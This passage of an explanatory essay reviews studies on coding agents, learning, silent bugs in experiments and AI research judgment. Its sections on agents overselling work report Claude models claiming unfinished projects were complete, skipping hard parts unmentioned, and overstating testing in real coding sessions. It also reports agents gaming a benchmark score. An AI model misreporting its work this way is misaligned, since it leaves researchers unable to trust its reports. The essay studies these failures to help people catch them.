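Students who accepted the agent's edits one file at a time scored 78% on the questions about their code, while those who let edits through automatically scored 62%. But the careful reviewers also knew more to begin with, and they still scored below the chatbot group's average. The six students who asked the agent to explain the code scored 64%, about the same as those who simply pasted in the instructions, which doesn't fit well with Shen and Tamkin's patterns. The mismatch may be chance, or asking for an overview of a whole project may teach less than asking about something you are trying to write.

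These students judged their understanding of their code fairly well, unlike the developers in METR's trial, who badly misjudged how much time AI saved them. The agent group rated their own understanding lower, and in both groups the students who thought they understood more usually did. The students still preferred the agent. Some saw no need to review its changes because they could see the game working. A researcher who measures deception sees only a percentage, which doesn't show whether the program works.

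### What people remember

Both experiments tested people within minutes. Bergh, Vassar and colleagues (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, tested their participants again two days later. They gave three introductory C problems to 55 computer science students, nearly all with less than a year's experience of the language. One group could use ChatGPT and the other Google with its AI features turned off.

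The ChatGPT group scored 89% on the problems and the Google group 69%. But on ten questions about the work they had just done, the ChatGPT group scored 41% and the Google group 53%. After 48 hours, the scores were 39% and 52%. Both groups forgot at about the same rate, so the students with ChatGPT seem to have learned less in the first place. At 48 hours, 41% of them couldn't recall a single line of the code they had submitted, compared with 4% of the Google group.

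One reason could be that the Google group spent longer on the problems, about 24 minutes compared with 16. Bergh and colleagues can't separate the effect of spending more time from the effect of thinking harder. If time explains most of the gap, a newcomer could use an assistant and spend the eight minutes they save studying the result.

Using AI as a tutor can also go wrong. One student asked ChatGPT for questions and hints instead of solutions. ChatGPT repeated and contradicted itself, and the student ran out of time on the second problem. Current models would probably do better.

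Bergh and colleagues tested what students remembered about three problems but didn't ask them to solve a new one, so the study provides little evidence about whether the students had become better programmers.

### Practice over several years

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) covers a much longer period, following 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Yao distinguishes between using AI to replace practice and using it to support practice. Someone who attempts a problem and asks for a hint has practised, while someone who pastes in the problem and submits the AI's answer has not, though both may end up with the same correct program.

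Codeforces doesn't record who uses AI, so Yao inferred it from how people submitted their solutions. The signs were solving more problems on the first attempt, needing fewer attempts overall, and making fewer quick retries after a failure. To separate people who had let AI replace their practice from those who hadn't, Yao looked at who had reached the finals of two major contests that ban AI and supervise contestants in person. The first group would be unlikely to qualify.

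Among users who hadn't reached those finals, those with signs of AI use one standard deviation stronger improved more slowly after ChatGPT's release, gaining about 18 fewer rating points, or roughly 6% of the average gain of 300. Yao found no clear relationship among finalists. But among finalists in the university contest who had started competing after GitHub Copilot appeared, those who moved further towards AI-style practice were on teams that solved slightly more problems without AI. The difference was about 0.16 problems, and the average team solved about five.

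This pattern fits the idea that AI harms people who use it to avoid practice and helps people who use it to practise, but the evidence is weak. The change in how people practised didn't clearly start when the AI tools appeared, and it was largest on the problems that AI handled worst. The difference between finalists and other users was barely statistically significant and depended partly on which users stayed active. Yao presents the results as associations, and the distinction between the two kinds of use is an interpretation of them.

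Yao also describes a three-month experiment by Autor and colleagues with patent lawyers. In a later task without AI, junior lawyers who had used AI did no better on average than those who hadn't, but more of them did either well or badly. AI may have helped some of them learn and caused others to learn less. Newcomers to alignment research could well differ in the same way.

### Results from whole courses

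*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) gives a less worrying picture of how AI affects learning than the single-session experiments do. It combines ten studies of learning, with 1,069 school and university students in total. Most of the studies followed students for weeks, and three for more than ten weeks. The literature search ended in December 2025, so the meta-analysis doesn't include the experiments by Shen and Tamkin, Balepur and colleagues, or Bergh and colleagues.

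To compare different exams, they used Hedges' g. It is the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a small correction for small samples:

g = J(x̄ with AI − x̄ without AI)/s

Here s is the standard deviation and J is the correction, a number slightly below 1. A g of 0.5 means that students with AI scored half a standard deviation higher.

Overall, AI had no statistically significant effect on learning (g = 0.14, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.18 to 0.47). Students with AI did much better than students without it when they could use it in the exam (g = 0.76), but about the same when they couldn't (g = −0.06, with an interval from −0.36 to 0.24). The higher scores in exams that allowed AI mostly show that it helps people finish tasks, so only the exams without AI tested skill.

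So students who used AI during a course did about as well without it as students who had never had it. The interval is consistent with a moderate loss or a small gain, and six of the ten studies didn't randomly assign students. Still, if delegating code usually did as much damage as the Trio trial suggests, we would expect a clear loss here. Courses may protect students because they set exercises, repeat material and end in an exam they want to pass. A newcomer working alone on a 30-hour project has none of these unless they arrange them.

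Maier and colleagues also combined 14 studies of productivity and found a moderate gain (g = 0.33). The gain was large in laboratory experiments (0.73) but not clearly different from zero in companies (0.19) or open-source projects (0.01). This fits METR's suggestion that AI may help much more with small new projects, such as a first alignment experiment. However, the studies are from 2022 to 2025, and agents have improved a lot since then.

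### Whether forgetting the syntax matters

One student in the website study asked what the point was of learning all this when AI could build it. Researchers could similarly argue that they have always looked up function names, and that nobody needs to remember a line of code that an agent can rewrite in seconds.

This is a good reply to some of the findings. The students whom Bergh and colleagues tested lost little of value when they forgot a particular line of C. The largest effect in the website study was for telling your own snippet from an equivalent one, which a researcher hardly ever needs to do. The two groups were equally good at predicting what would happen if the code changed, which is far more useful. (Balepur and colleagues suggest that those questions may have been too easy.)

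In the Trio trial, the developers with AI did worse on the quiz even though it had no questions about writing code. Shen and Tamkin left those out because people can fix syntax with a quick search, and tested debugging, reading code and concepts instead. The students with the agent were also much worse at saying what a piece of their code was for, and a researcher who doesn't know that may not know what they have measured.

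### What an alignment experiment requires

None of the people in these studies was a newcomer to alignment research. They were developers, programming students and competitive programmers, so nearly all could code or were taking a course in it. The BCG trial comes closer to testing newcomers because it included people who had never coded. In that trial, ChatGPT made little difference to what participants knew afterwards.

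Newcomers might learn less than these participants, because people who start with less knowledge seem to understand an agent's code less well. Or they might learn more, since they have months to learn and a reason to care, while Shen and Tamkin's developers got a flat fee of $150 for about an hour. Someone who can't program often wouldn't do the experiment at all without AI, so using it wouldn't reduce what they understand.

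The subject matter differs too. Suppose the psychologist wants to know whether the fine-tuned chatbot internally distinguishes its lies from its honest answers. A common method is a linear probe, a simple classifier that someone trains on a model's activations. The psychologist collects 1,000 answers, half of them lies, and records the activations at one layer for each. For a model of 7 billion weights, that is typically a list of 4,096 numbers, h. The probe estimates the probability that an answer is a lie as

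p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Training consists of finding the 4,096 weights w and the constant b that best fit 800 of the answers. The psychologist then tests the probe on the other 200.

An agent can write this program in minutes, and the psychologist doesn't need to remember any of the commands. They do need to know why the program tests the probe on 200 separate answers. With 4,096 numbers per answer and only 800 answers, a probe can almost always fit the training set perfectly, even if someone assigns the labels "lie" and "honest" at random. So 100% accuracy on the training answers doesn't show that the probe can detect lies. On the 200 test answers, a probe trained on random labels should get about half right.

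The psychologist also needs to know where in the answer the program records the activations. Suppose most of the lies happen to be "yes" and most of the honest answers "no". If the program records activations just after that word, the probe can score well by detecting the word. The psychologist has to know that a line of code chooses the position and be able to find out what it does, but they don't have to know how to write it.

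The psychologist then has to interpret the result. If all the lies came from conversations about selling, the probe may have learned to recognise selling. Testing it on lies on other subjects would help settle this. Even if the probe does detect lies, that only shows that the information is present in the activations. To find out whether the model uses it, the psychologist could change the activations in the direction w and see whether the model lies more or less often, much as in Nanda's exercise with the happiness vector.

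A psychologist's training helps with some of this. If the lies differ from the honest answers in topic as well as truth, topic is a confound, and learning to avoid confounds is a large part of that training. The point about 4,096 numbers is less likely to be familiar, though anyone who has fitted a regression with too many variables has seen a similar problem. The point about the position of the activations is specific to language models, so the psychologist will have to learn it from the assistant, a mentor or a tutorial.

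To understand a probe, the psychologist therefore mostly needs to understand concepts, though they also need to read some code. Shen and Tamkin found that delegating to AI can harm both conceptual understanding and code reading, but that people who asked about concepts did about as well as people without AI. A newcomer could ask about concepts too. Before shuffling the labels, moving to an earlier word or switching to lies about another topic, they could write down how they expect the test accuracy to change. They could then run that version and ask the assistant to explain any result that surprises them. This takes a few extra minutes per run and no knowledge of PyTorch commands.

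## Can a newcomer catch errors that raise no alarm?

Writing down a prediction before each run helps a newcomer notice a result that looks wrong, but not a bug that produces the result they hoped for.

A silent bug can do much more harm than a crash, because the researcher may write up a wrong number and plan the next experiment around it. A crash stops the program with an error message and leaves no result to publish, and an agent can often fix the problem within minutes.

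### How failed requests can look like safety

Suppose a researcher wants to test whether a new safety instruction makes a chatbot give fewer harmful answers. They send it 200 risky prompts without the instruction (the baseline) and the same 200 with it (the treatment). Some requests fail, and the program saves an empty answer for each one. The coding agent sensibly wrote it this way so that a failure wouldn't stop the run. But the grader marks empty answers as safe because they contain nothing harmful.

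| | Baseline | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts sent | 200 | 200 |
| Failed requests | 40 | 100 |
| Prompts answered | 160 | 100 |
| Harmful answers | 64 | 40 |
| Harmful share of all prompts | 32% | 20% |
| Harmful share of answered prompts | 40% | 40% |

The program divides the number of harmful answers by all 200 prompts, including those the chatbot failed to answer, and reports a fall from 32% without the instruction to 20% with it. But the answers the chatbot did give were harmful just as often either way. The instruction only made the chatbot fail to answer more often, perhaps because it took longer to reply and more requests timed out.

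A significance test wouldn't catch the error. The gap is 12 percentage points with a standard error of about 4.3, which gives p ≈ 0.006. Sending 2,000 prompts instead of 200 would make the false result look even more certain.

Counting the failures exposes the problem immediately, because 100 failures out of 200 is alarming in any experiment. Reading a random sample of the raw treatment answers almost certainly exposes it too. Half of them are blank, so the chance that ten random ones include no blanks is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. But the sample has to come from all the treatment answers. A researcher who reads only the answers marked harmful, which are the natural ones to check, will find 40 harmful answers and no blanks.

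Leaving out the failed requests doesn't fully fix the experiment either, because harmful answers may be the ones that time out. The true rate could be from 32% to 52% for the baseline and from 20% to 70% for the treatment, depending on what the missing answers would have been. The researcher needs to rerun the failed prompts until nearly all of them have answers.

### A false result that survived until the final review

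*Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (Otterson, 2026) describes a real case much like this one. Otterson wanted to know whether a model is better at finding gaps in software tests when a different company's model wrote them. The experiment used mutation testing, in which a tool makes small deliberate changes to a working program and counts how many the tests catch. An Anthropic model wrote the first tests for five Python programs. Then either the same model or one from OpenAI wrote more tests, aimed at the changes that the first tests had missed.

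In the first analysis, 217 of the changes were caught only with the OpenAI model's help, and no changes were caught only with the Anthropic model's help. If each of those 217 changes had been equally likely to be caught with either model, the chance of all of them being caught with the same one would be 2 × 0.5²¹⁷, or about 9.5 × 10⁻⁶⁶.

The real cause was a setting in Otterson's software that limited each of the Anthropic model's replies to 16,000 tokens but put no such limit on the OpenAI model. The Anthropic model wrote much longer replies, so some were cut off. The software rejected the incomplete tests, recorded a reason that sounded unrelated, and gave the model no credit. After Otterson raised the limit and reran the affected parts, the count was 5 to 0, and p rose to 0.0625.

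Part of that change arose because Otterson dropped one program from the comparison after four attempts to rerun it failed. That program accounted for 185 of the 217 disagreements. The clearest evidence comes from another program, where a lead of 32 to 0 disappeared, although it was rerun only once.

Otterson had been unusually careful, fixing the hypotheses and the statistical test in advance and adding a dry run and a probe to confirm that the software picked up newly written tests. These safeguards caught several other errors but missed this one, because nothing crashed and the recorded reason looked plausible. A sceptical review of the finished analysis, done after all the runs had ended, found it by examining why those particular replies had failed. Anyone can ask that question without reading code, but they have to be suspicious of a result that looks like a great success.

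In a follow-up experiment with a limit of 32,000 tokens, three more replies hit the limit. This time the software recorded each one as cut off. Recording the failures didn't prevent them, but it let Otterson see them and take them into account.

### How well agents repair planted bugs

A newcomer might hope the agent will find such errors itself. Wu, Qiang and colleagues tested how well agents do this in *BuggyMLE*, published in November 2026. They started with 22 working machine learning projects, each built for a past competition on Kaggle, a website where people compete to make the best predictions.

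An agent explored each project and planted errors wherever they would fit, from the code that loads the data to the code that writes the predictions. Scripts then ran the project and kept the changes only if they crashed it or lowered its score by clearly more than the normal variation between runs. Wu and colleagues also applied each change alone to the clean project to find out which ones caused the crash or lower score.

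Other agents then received the damaged project and the score a clean version should reach. A repair counted as full only if it brought the score back to at least 99% of the original and another model confirmed that the agent had fixed every bug.

| Model | Full repair, 1 bug | Full repair, 5 bugs | Full repair, 10 bugs | Single bugs fixed in 10-bug projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95% | 32% | 14% | 81% |
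| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 91% | 27% | 32% | 84% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 77% | 18% | 0% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 64% | 5% | 0% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27% | 14% | 14% | 22% |

The best models are very good at finding a single bug, but when there are ten, they usually leave at least one unfixed. This is roughly what we would expect, since an agent that fixes each bug independently with probability 0.81 fixes all ten with probability 0.81¹⁰, or about 12%.

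A program can regain its original score and still contain bugs. Opus 5.5 brought the score back to its original level in 64% of the ten-bug projects but fully repaired only 14%, because it made up for the remaining bugs by improving other parts of the program. A newcomer who tells an agent to keep working until the baseline matches a published figure could therefore get a matching score from a program that still has bugs.

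Nearly all of these bugs are silent in the usual sense that the program still finishes. Wu and colleagues reserve the word for a harder group of bugs that leave the validation score unchanged. The validation score comes from examples the developer sets aside to check progress, and the test score comes from separate examples kept for the final evaluation. In one project, an error shifted the labels by one position. The validation score, the only one the developer would have seen, stayed at 0.953 while the test score fell to 0.017.

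All ten models that Wu and colleagues examined bug by bug fixed a smaller share of the bugs that didn't lower the validation score than of those that did. Models differed especially widely on bugs in the code that writes out predictions, which usually runs after validation. Opus 5.5 fixed 76% of those, Sonnet 5.5 fixed 69%, Sonnet 5 fixed 19%, and a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, fixed 4%. After Wu and colleagues trained the small model on thousands of repairs, it fixed 83%. Agents may therefore soon get much better at fixing such bugs.

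These figures probably overstate how well an agent working for a newcomer would currently find bugs. The agents in the study were told to find bugs and given a target score, while a newcomer's agent often treats its work as finished and has no target to compare its result with. But Wu and colleagues limited each agent to 80 steps and turned off extended thinking for the Claude models, so the same models might do better without those limits.

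Reading the comments in the code may not help much, because many of the planted bugs came with a comment giving a sensible-sounding reason for the change. An experienced practitioner judged 27 of 30 sampled bugs plausible in real projects. The most realistic bugs were the hardest to fix, and Sonnet 5 completely removed 16% of them, compared with 27% to 28% of the rest.

### Where real silent bugs are

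Automatic checkers can find some silent bugs without a language model. *torchtest2* (Gwardys, 2026) presents a free tool that runs 18 checks on a PyTorch model, usually in about a second. One check replaces a single example in a batch and confirms that the outputs for the other examples don't change. On 191 models not used in its development, the tool caught 78% of planted bugs.

It did far better than a commonly recommended check, which is to train the model on one small batch and see whether the loss falls. That check caught 22%. The loss can fall even in a model that mixes up its examples or ignores the mask marking which tokens are padding.

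Even experienced engineers publish silent bugs. The tool also found one in timm, a widely used library of image models, where one model's prediction for an image depended on which other images were in the same batch.

But Gwardys also tried the tool on bugs that people had made by accident, and it could not detect most of the silent ones. Other researchers had collected 28 PyTorch problems from the question site Stack Overflow and reproduced them. Of these, 13 crashed, 6 turned out to be questions instead of bugs, and 9 were silent. The tool could in principle detect 3 of those 9 and 3 of 18 silent errors from a second collection, or 6 of 27 in total. It flagged all five that Gwardys managed to test, so the checks work well on the errors they cover.

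Most of the others were in the code around the model. In one, the program shuffled the inputs and the labels separately, so the inputs no longer matched their labels. In another, it calculated accuracy from two arrays whose shapes didn't match, and PyTorch expanded one to fit the other without raising an error. These are small collections, and many of the errors in the second come from training on several machines at once, which a newcomer is unlikely to do. Still, a psychologist running the sales-dialogue experiment would download a model that others had built and tested, so nearly all the new code would be the kind that this tool can't check.

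Agents probably already avoid the best-known silent bugs. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) had an agent build benchmarks for other agents, with a language model reviewing the drafts. The reviewer flagged two tasks in one draft as textbook training errors widely discussed on Stack Overflow, and the agents attempting them scored close to the maximum. The errors that remain in a newcomer's project are more likely to be specific to that experiment, with no well-known answer for the agent to draw on.

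### Asking the model about its own code

In its guide, BlueDot tells participants to question the model that wrote the code until they feel sure nothing is wrong. This works only if the model can identify its mistakes when questioned.

*Confident and Wrong* (Mehta, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that newcomers can catch such errors. Mehta had each of four models try to fix 50 real bugs from public Python projects, with five attempts per bug, and ran the projects' own tests on every fix. GPT-5 submitted a fix every time, and 44% of its fixes passed. On 19 of the 50 bugs, all five of its fixes were wrong.

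For almost every bug, a model got either all five attempts right or all five wrong. If failures were mostly bad luck, many more bugs would have two or three successes. Mehta concludes that the models misread the problem in the same way each time, and adds that the wrong fixes for a bug closely resembled one another. The resemblance is weaker evidence than the all-or-nothing pattern, because Mehta compared these fixes with fixes for different bugs, and even unrelated attempts at the same bug would edit some of the same lines. However, some bugs may have been too hard for the models, which could also explain why all five attempts failed.

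Getting the same answer twice from one model is therefore only weak evidence that the answer is right. Asking a different model helps more, but models often fail on the same bugs. GPT-5 failed all five attempts at 19 bugs, Llama 4 failed all five at 33, and about 17 bugs were in both groups. Because Llama 4 failed on most of the bugs, chance alone would produce an overlap of 12 or 13, so the actual overlap was only modestly higher than chance. All four models failed every attempt at 8 of the bugs. On 16 others, only one model failed every time, so a second opinion might have helped.

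Mehta also tried changing the instructions. When GPT-5 had to explain its understanding of the bug before editing, its success rate went from 44.4% to 46.0%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's went from 65.2% to 64.8%. When GPT-5 had to write a failing test first, its success rate was 44.0%.

In a separate test, Mehta gave the models bug reports for code that was already fixed. The models edited the correct code in 60% to 90% of runs. Pressing a model to find something wrong could therefore introduce a bug.

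All four models are now out of date, and Mehta tested repeated attempts at a repair, which is different from answering questions about finished code. An advantage of asking questions is that the answers are in plain language. If a model misunderstood what the researcher wanted, an accurate summary describes the misunderstanding, and a psychologist may recognise it even though the model doesn't. This works much better with specific questions, because "Is the analysis correct?" encourages the model to say yes. The answer to "What does the program record when a request fails?" should be "an empty string", and asking "How does the grader score an empty string?" would then expose the false safety gain. But the newcomer has to know that requests can fail to ask those questions.

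### When agents oversell their work

An agent's summary of its work can be wrong. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt wrote that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 often reported work as finished when it wasn't. Greenblatt once gave Opus 4.5 a small project that included reproducing a paper on the reversal curse, the finding that models which learn "A is B" often fail to infer "B is A". The model often skipped substantial parts of the project without mentioning it in its write-up. It typically left out the harder parts, whose results were difficult to check automatically.

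When Greenblatt asked the model "did you complete the full instructions?", it typically answered straight away that it hadn't. A newcomer can ask this at the end of every session with almost no effort.

Using a second copy of the model as a reviewer helped too, but less reliably. Reviewers often missed cheating unless they were told what kind to look for, and even then a confident write-up sometimes fooled them. Greenblatt gave the models unusually hard tasks and let them work alone for a long time, which makes overselling more likely. Greenblatt thought there was about a 70% chance that the problem would be much smaller within a year on tasks of similar relative difficulty.

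Other researchers have tried to measure how common overselling is. They had a language model search about 8,600 real coding sessions, some from a public dataset and some from their own organisation, for messages that made the work sound more complete or better tested than it was. It found overselling in 34.7% of the public sessions and 5.7% of the organisation's own. Severe cases, meaning blatant deception or serious consequences such as untested code going live, appeared in 1.8% of the public sessions.

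The sessions weren't a random sample, and different models appeared in different parts of it, so the figures don't show which model is more honest. The sixfold difference between the two sources suggests that the rate of overselling depends heavily on who uses the agent and for what. Neither figure is a good estimate for alignment experiments. Even at the lower rate of 5.7%, though, a project of 20 independent sessions would have a 69% chance of containing at least one case. A case can be mild by these standards and still ruin an experiment. An agent that falsely reports running the comparison on honest dialogues has deployed nothing, but it leaves the researcher without a control group.

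### Why a detailed plan isn't enough

One response is to write a very precise plan and have the agent, or another agent, confirm that the code follows it. People who favour this approach often assume that code for an experiment is easy to check. The objection is that code is easy to check in programming competitions, where an automatic checker compares its output with known answers, but mostly not in experiments.

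No plan covers every decision the code requires. For example, "Measure the share of harmful answers" doesn't specify how to count a failed request, and a program that counts it as safe arguably follows the plan. Researchers usually discover such gaps while writing the code, because they have to decide how to fill them. When an agent writes the code, it makes those decisions and may not mention them. Passing tests don't rule out a bad choice either, since most tests check that data get from one step to the next, not that the final number measures what the researcher thinks it does.

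Later experiments are much less likely to expose a bug that makes an idea look good than one that makes a promising idea look bad, because a disappointed researcher goes looking for the reason.

This is a strong argument against relying on the plan alone, but it doesn't show that the newcomer must read every line. The newcomer could ask the agent to keep a plain-language list of every decision it makes that the plan left open, and then review the list. An entry such as "I treated failed requests as safe" would stand out to almost anyone. But the list will omit any decision the agent doesn't identify as one, so the newcomer also has to test the program.

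### Checks that need little coding

The most useful test is often one whose correct result is known in advance, like the model told to lie every time. In the safety experiment, the researcher could swap in a chatbot that gives a harmful answer to every prompt, so the correct result is 100%. The program would report 80% if 40 requests failed and 50% if 100 failed, exposing the bug. A chatbot that refuses everything would not expose it, because the program would correctly report 0% with or without the bug. Researchers therefore need both a test that should give 0% and one that should give 100%.

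The test also has to resemble the real run. If the harmful answers come from a file on the researcher's computer, no request can fail, so the program will pass even if it mishandles failed requests. Similarly, a short test reply would never have reached Otterson's 16,000-token limit. Writing good test cases mostly takes knowledge of the subject. If the program scores deception, a psychologist could include a half-truth, an honest mistake and a refusal, decide in advance how each should be scored, and leave the rest of the test to an agent.

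Shuffling the labels checks for a different problem, test answers that also appear in the training data. A lie-detecting probe trained on shuffled labels should score about 50%, and with 200 test answers the score should nearly always be between 43% and 57%. If 60 of those answers were also in the training data with the same shuffled labels, a probe that had memorised them would get all 60 right and about half of the other 140, for a score of about 65%. The newcomer only has to ask for the shuffle and know what score to expect, though the shuffle must come before the program copies or splits the data.

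Shuffling the labels won't reveal a confound. A probe that detects selling instead of lying will do well with the real labels and fall to 50% with shuffled ones, as a lie detector would. Shuffling won't reveal the failed requests either, because randomly reassigning answers to baseline and treatment removes any difference between them, including a false one.

Reading transcripts is better for both of those. The newcomer should read the text exactly as the model returned it and sample answers from every combination of condition and verdict. Blank answers and replies that stop mid-sentence are easy to spot. A topic that appears only among the lies is also easy to spot, at least for someone trained to look for confounds. Comparing a few rows of the final results file with the original examples also helps. In the project where the test score fell to 0.017, a few rows would probably have shown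 that the labels were wrong. But transcripts won't reveal leaked test questions or a wrong step size.

Independent reimplementation can catch more kinds of errors than any of these checks. Someone writes a second version of the program from the same plan, without seeing the first, and compares the results. Nanda recommends doing this by hand for key experiments. A newcomer who can't do that can give the plan to another company's model in a fresh session. Both versions should start from the same saved answers, because otherwise ordinary randomness would make their results differ.

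The newcomer then asks for a list of every answer that the two versions scored differently. If one version counts failed requests as safe and the other leaves them out, the list will consist of blank answers, and the newcomer can see what happened without reading either program. Comparing only the totals can miss errors that cancel out. Agreement between two models is weaker evidence than agreement between two people, because Mehta's models often failed on the same bugs. If the plan is wrong, both versions will be wrong in the same way, so comparing them won't reveal the error.

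Newcomers can also test an AI reviewer before trusting it, by having an agent plant a bug in a copy of the program and seeing whether the reviewer finds it. If it doesn't, its approval of the real program is weak evidence that the program is correct. The reviewer will probably do better with a list of specific things to look for, as Greenblatt found. Wu and colleagues judged that 79% of the changes they originally planted broke some general rule of good practice, such as keeping predictions in the same order as the examples they belong to, so a fairly short list could cover many bugs.

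These checks work best on text that the newcomer can read and judge, and are harder to apply to activations. A newcomer can have an agent record the activations for one sentence with two different libraries and compare them, which should reveal whether the program saved the wrong layer. But they have to know that this mistake is possible to think of checking for it. If they have only an hour a week with a mentor, the code that records activations is probably the part to review together.

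## Has research judgment become the scarcer skill?

Researchers can write bug-free code to study a question that wasn't worth asking. The sales-dialogue experiment, for example, might run perfectly and only confirm what other researchers already expected. As agents make experiments less work, newcomers spend less of their time writing code and have to decide more often what to run next.

### What judgment is worth when experiments are cheap

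Better judgment about which experiments to run is worth more to people who run more of them. Suppose a newcomer who codes by hand runs 5 experiments a month, and 20% of them turn out to be worth running. If better judgment raised that share to 30%, the newcomer would gain half a useful experiment a month. If the same person ran 25 experiments a month with an agent, the same improvement would add 2.5.

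In this example, the agent still helps more than better judgment does. It takes the newcomer from one useful experiment a month to five, even if they choose experiments as badly as before. The argument is only that time spent improving judgment is more useful now than it used to be. Employers seem to agree, since some that MATS interviewed are already looking for Iterators with extreme research taste.

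But easy experiments can also make judgment matter less, because someone who can try everything doesn't need to choose well. Suppose the newcomer needs only one success, such as a training method that stops a model from lying, and each attempt has a 20% chance of working. With 5 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. If better judgment raises the chance per attempt to 30%, the 67% becomes 83%. With 25 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 99.6% without the better judgment and 99.99% with it, so the judgment makes almost no difference.

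Which argument applies depends mostly on how easily the newcomer can recognise a success. Brute-force search works when a program can score each attempt with little compute and the score is hard to game. The agents in Anthropic's weak-to-strong study had a score like this, although they found ways to game it. They beat the researchers easily.

Nobody has a score for whether the sales-dialogue experiment teaches other researchers anything, so someone has to read the result and think about it. If that takes four hours per experiment, a newcomer with 40 hours a month can make use of only ten out of 25 experiments, and needs judgment to choose which ten. They also need judgment when experiments are expensive to run. An agent can write the fine-tuning code for a very large model in minutes, but the training still costs as much as before.

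### Models are better at designing experiments than at choosing problems

Brute search could make a newcomer's judgment less valuable, and so could models themselves, which may acquire good judgment. *TastyBench* (Mahajan, Yilin and yix, 2025) distinguishes choosing a problem from choosing how to tackle it, which includes designing experiments and interpreting the results. Models seem to be improving at these two skills at very different speeds.

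In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how well models design experiments for a given problem. They wrote eight new machine learning problems, on topics such as choosing training data and making a model resist adversarial prompts. The model being tested described each experiment in words. A separate coding agent, the same one every time, wrote and ran the code and reported the results, and the model then decided what to try next. Human experts worked through the same agent, roughly as a newcomer with a coding agent does. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one GPU.

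Jaffe and Sherburn compared how much computing the expert and the model needed to reach the same score:

compute multiplier = (expert's GPU hours)/(model's GPU hours)

If the expert took 20 hours to reach a score that the model reached in 10, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, even though it was compared with the best expert attempt on each problem. It cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts. The multiplier for leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

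The model had no more computing time than the experts, so it can't have won just by running more experiments. But Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose problems with quick feedback and an objective score, and they didn't ask the models which problems were worth solving.

In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) tested both the research questions and the research designs of 19 models by asking them to propose studies of American politics. Doctoral students and AI graders compared each proposal with a condensed version of a well-known paper by the political economist Jim Snyder, without knowing which was which. GPT-4's designs beat Snyder's only 9% of the time, but nearly all the leading models released in 2026 beat his more than half the time. Many of Snyder's papers are decades old, so the models had the advantage of newer methods. The graders still found many of the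 models' questions much less valuable than Snyder's.

However, the human graders didn't consistently agree on which questions were better. Hall and Myers wonder whether a model could learn to predict the quality of a research question in their field at all.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 proposals by AI agents with the papers that researchers in four areas of AI went on to publish in 2026. The agents were fairly good at finding the broad directions each field took, but much worse at turning them into the concrete approaches that researchers pursued. An approach that nobody published may still be good, so this is stronger evidence that models choose differently from people than that they choose badly.

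These results fit Africa's view that AI will automate strategic judgment last. They also suggest that newcomers can already get good advice from a model on how to test an idea, especially when the result is easy to score.

### Asking a model which project to choose

A newcomer with several ideas may ask a model which one to work on. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models make this kind of choice in AI safety.

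In one study, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals, three for each of 45 questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. For each question, four of them scored the proposals alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Before the discussions, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. After the discussions, agreement was 68% where a researcher felt strongly confident. To get a clearer standard, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs in which one confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other, and let no proposal appear in more than ten pairs. They estimate that other researchers agree with the preferred choice in 77% of the remaining 92 pairs.

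Claude Fable 5 did best of the 19 models tested, agreeing with the researchers 60% of the time. That is a weak result, because the best of 19 models guessing at random on the 92 pairs would typically also score about 60% (the standard error for one such model is about 5 percentage points). Fable 5 may have some real skill, since its score rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer. But Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, even though both were among the best models on general tests of agents.

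Fable 5 did especially badly when both proposals addressed the same research question, which is the kind of choice newcomers usually face. Given its overall score, it must have been right in only about a quarter of these 18 pairs, compared with 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions. Models tended to favour the proposal that answered the question more directly, despite instructions not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models improved by 17 points on the 18 same-question pairs.

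Eighteen pairs is a very small sample, but the finding is easy for a newcomer to act on. Someone who wants to know whether training on sales dialogues makes a model deceptive could show the model two proposals without explaining what prompted them. They should then repeat the question with the proposals in reverse order, because swapping them changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points.

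A commenter on *TASTE* objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal and that the models couldn't search the web. The criticism is fair, and a model with time to read the related papers might well do better. The benchmark also measures whether models agree with researchers, who may be wrong about which project would succeed. Still, there is currently little reason to let a model make the final choice. A model is probably more useful for finding earlier work on the same idea and listing ways the project could fail, which the newcomer can check.

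### What MATS's application data show

If judgment were now scarcer than engineering skill, we might expect coding ability to be a weak predictor of who does well in a research programme. An unsigned set of 31 analyses of application data from MATS (2026), dated 10 May, seems to show this. *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* examines whether scores on a standard coding test predicted who got into MATS and how mentors rated those who did.

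For admission, the analyst used AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen applicant whom MATS admitted had a higher test score than a randomly chosen one whom it rejected. An AUC of 0.5 means the test is no better than a coin flip, and 1 means that every admitted applicant outscored every rejected one. For the ratings, the analyst used a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 if there is no relationship.

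| Cohort | Applicants with a score | Admitted | AUC for admission | Fellows with ratings | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 499 | 60 | 0.71 | 57 | −0.11 |
| 8 | 894 | 72 | 0.70 | 70 | −0.18 |
| 9 | 924 | 117 | 0.78 | 71 | 0.02 |

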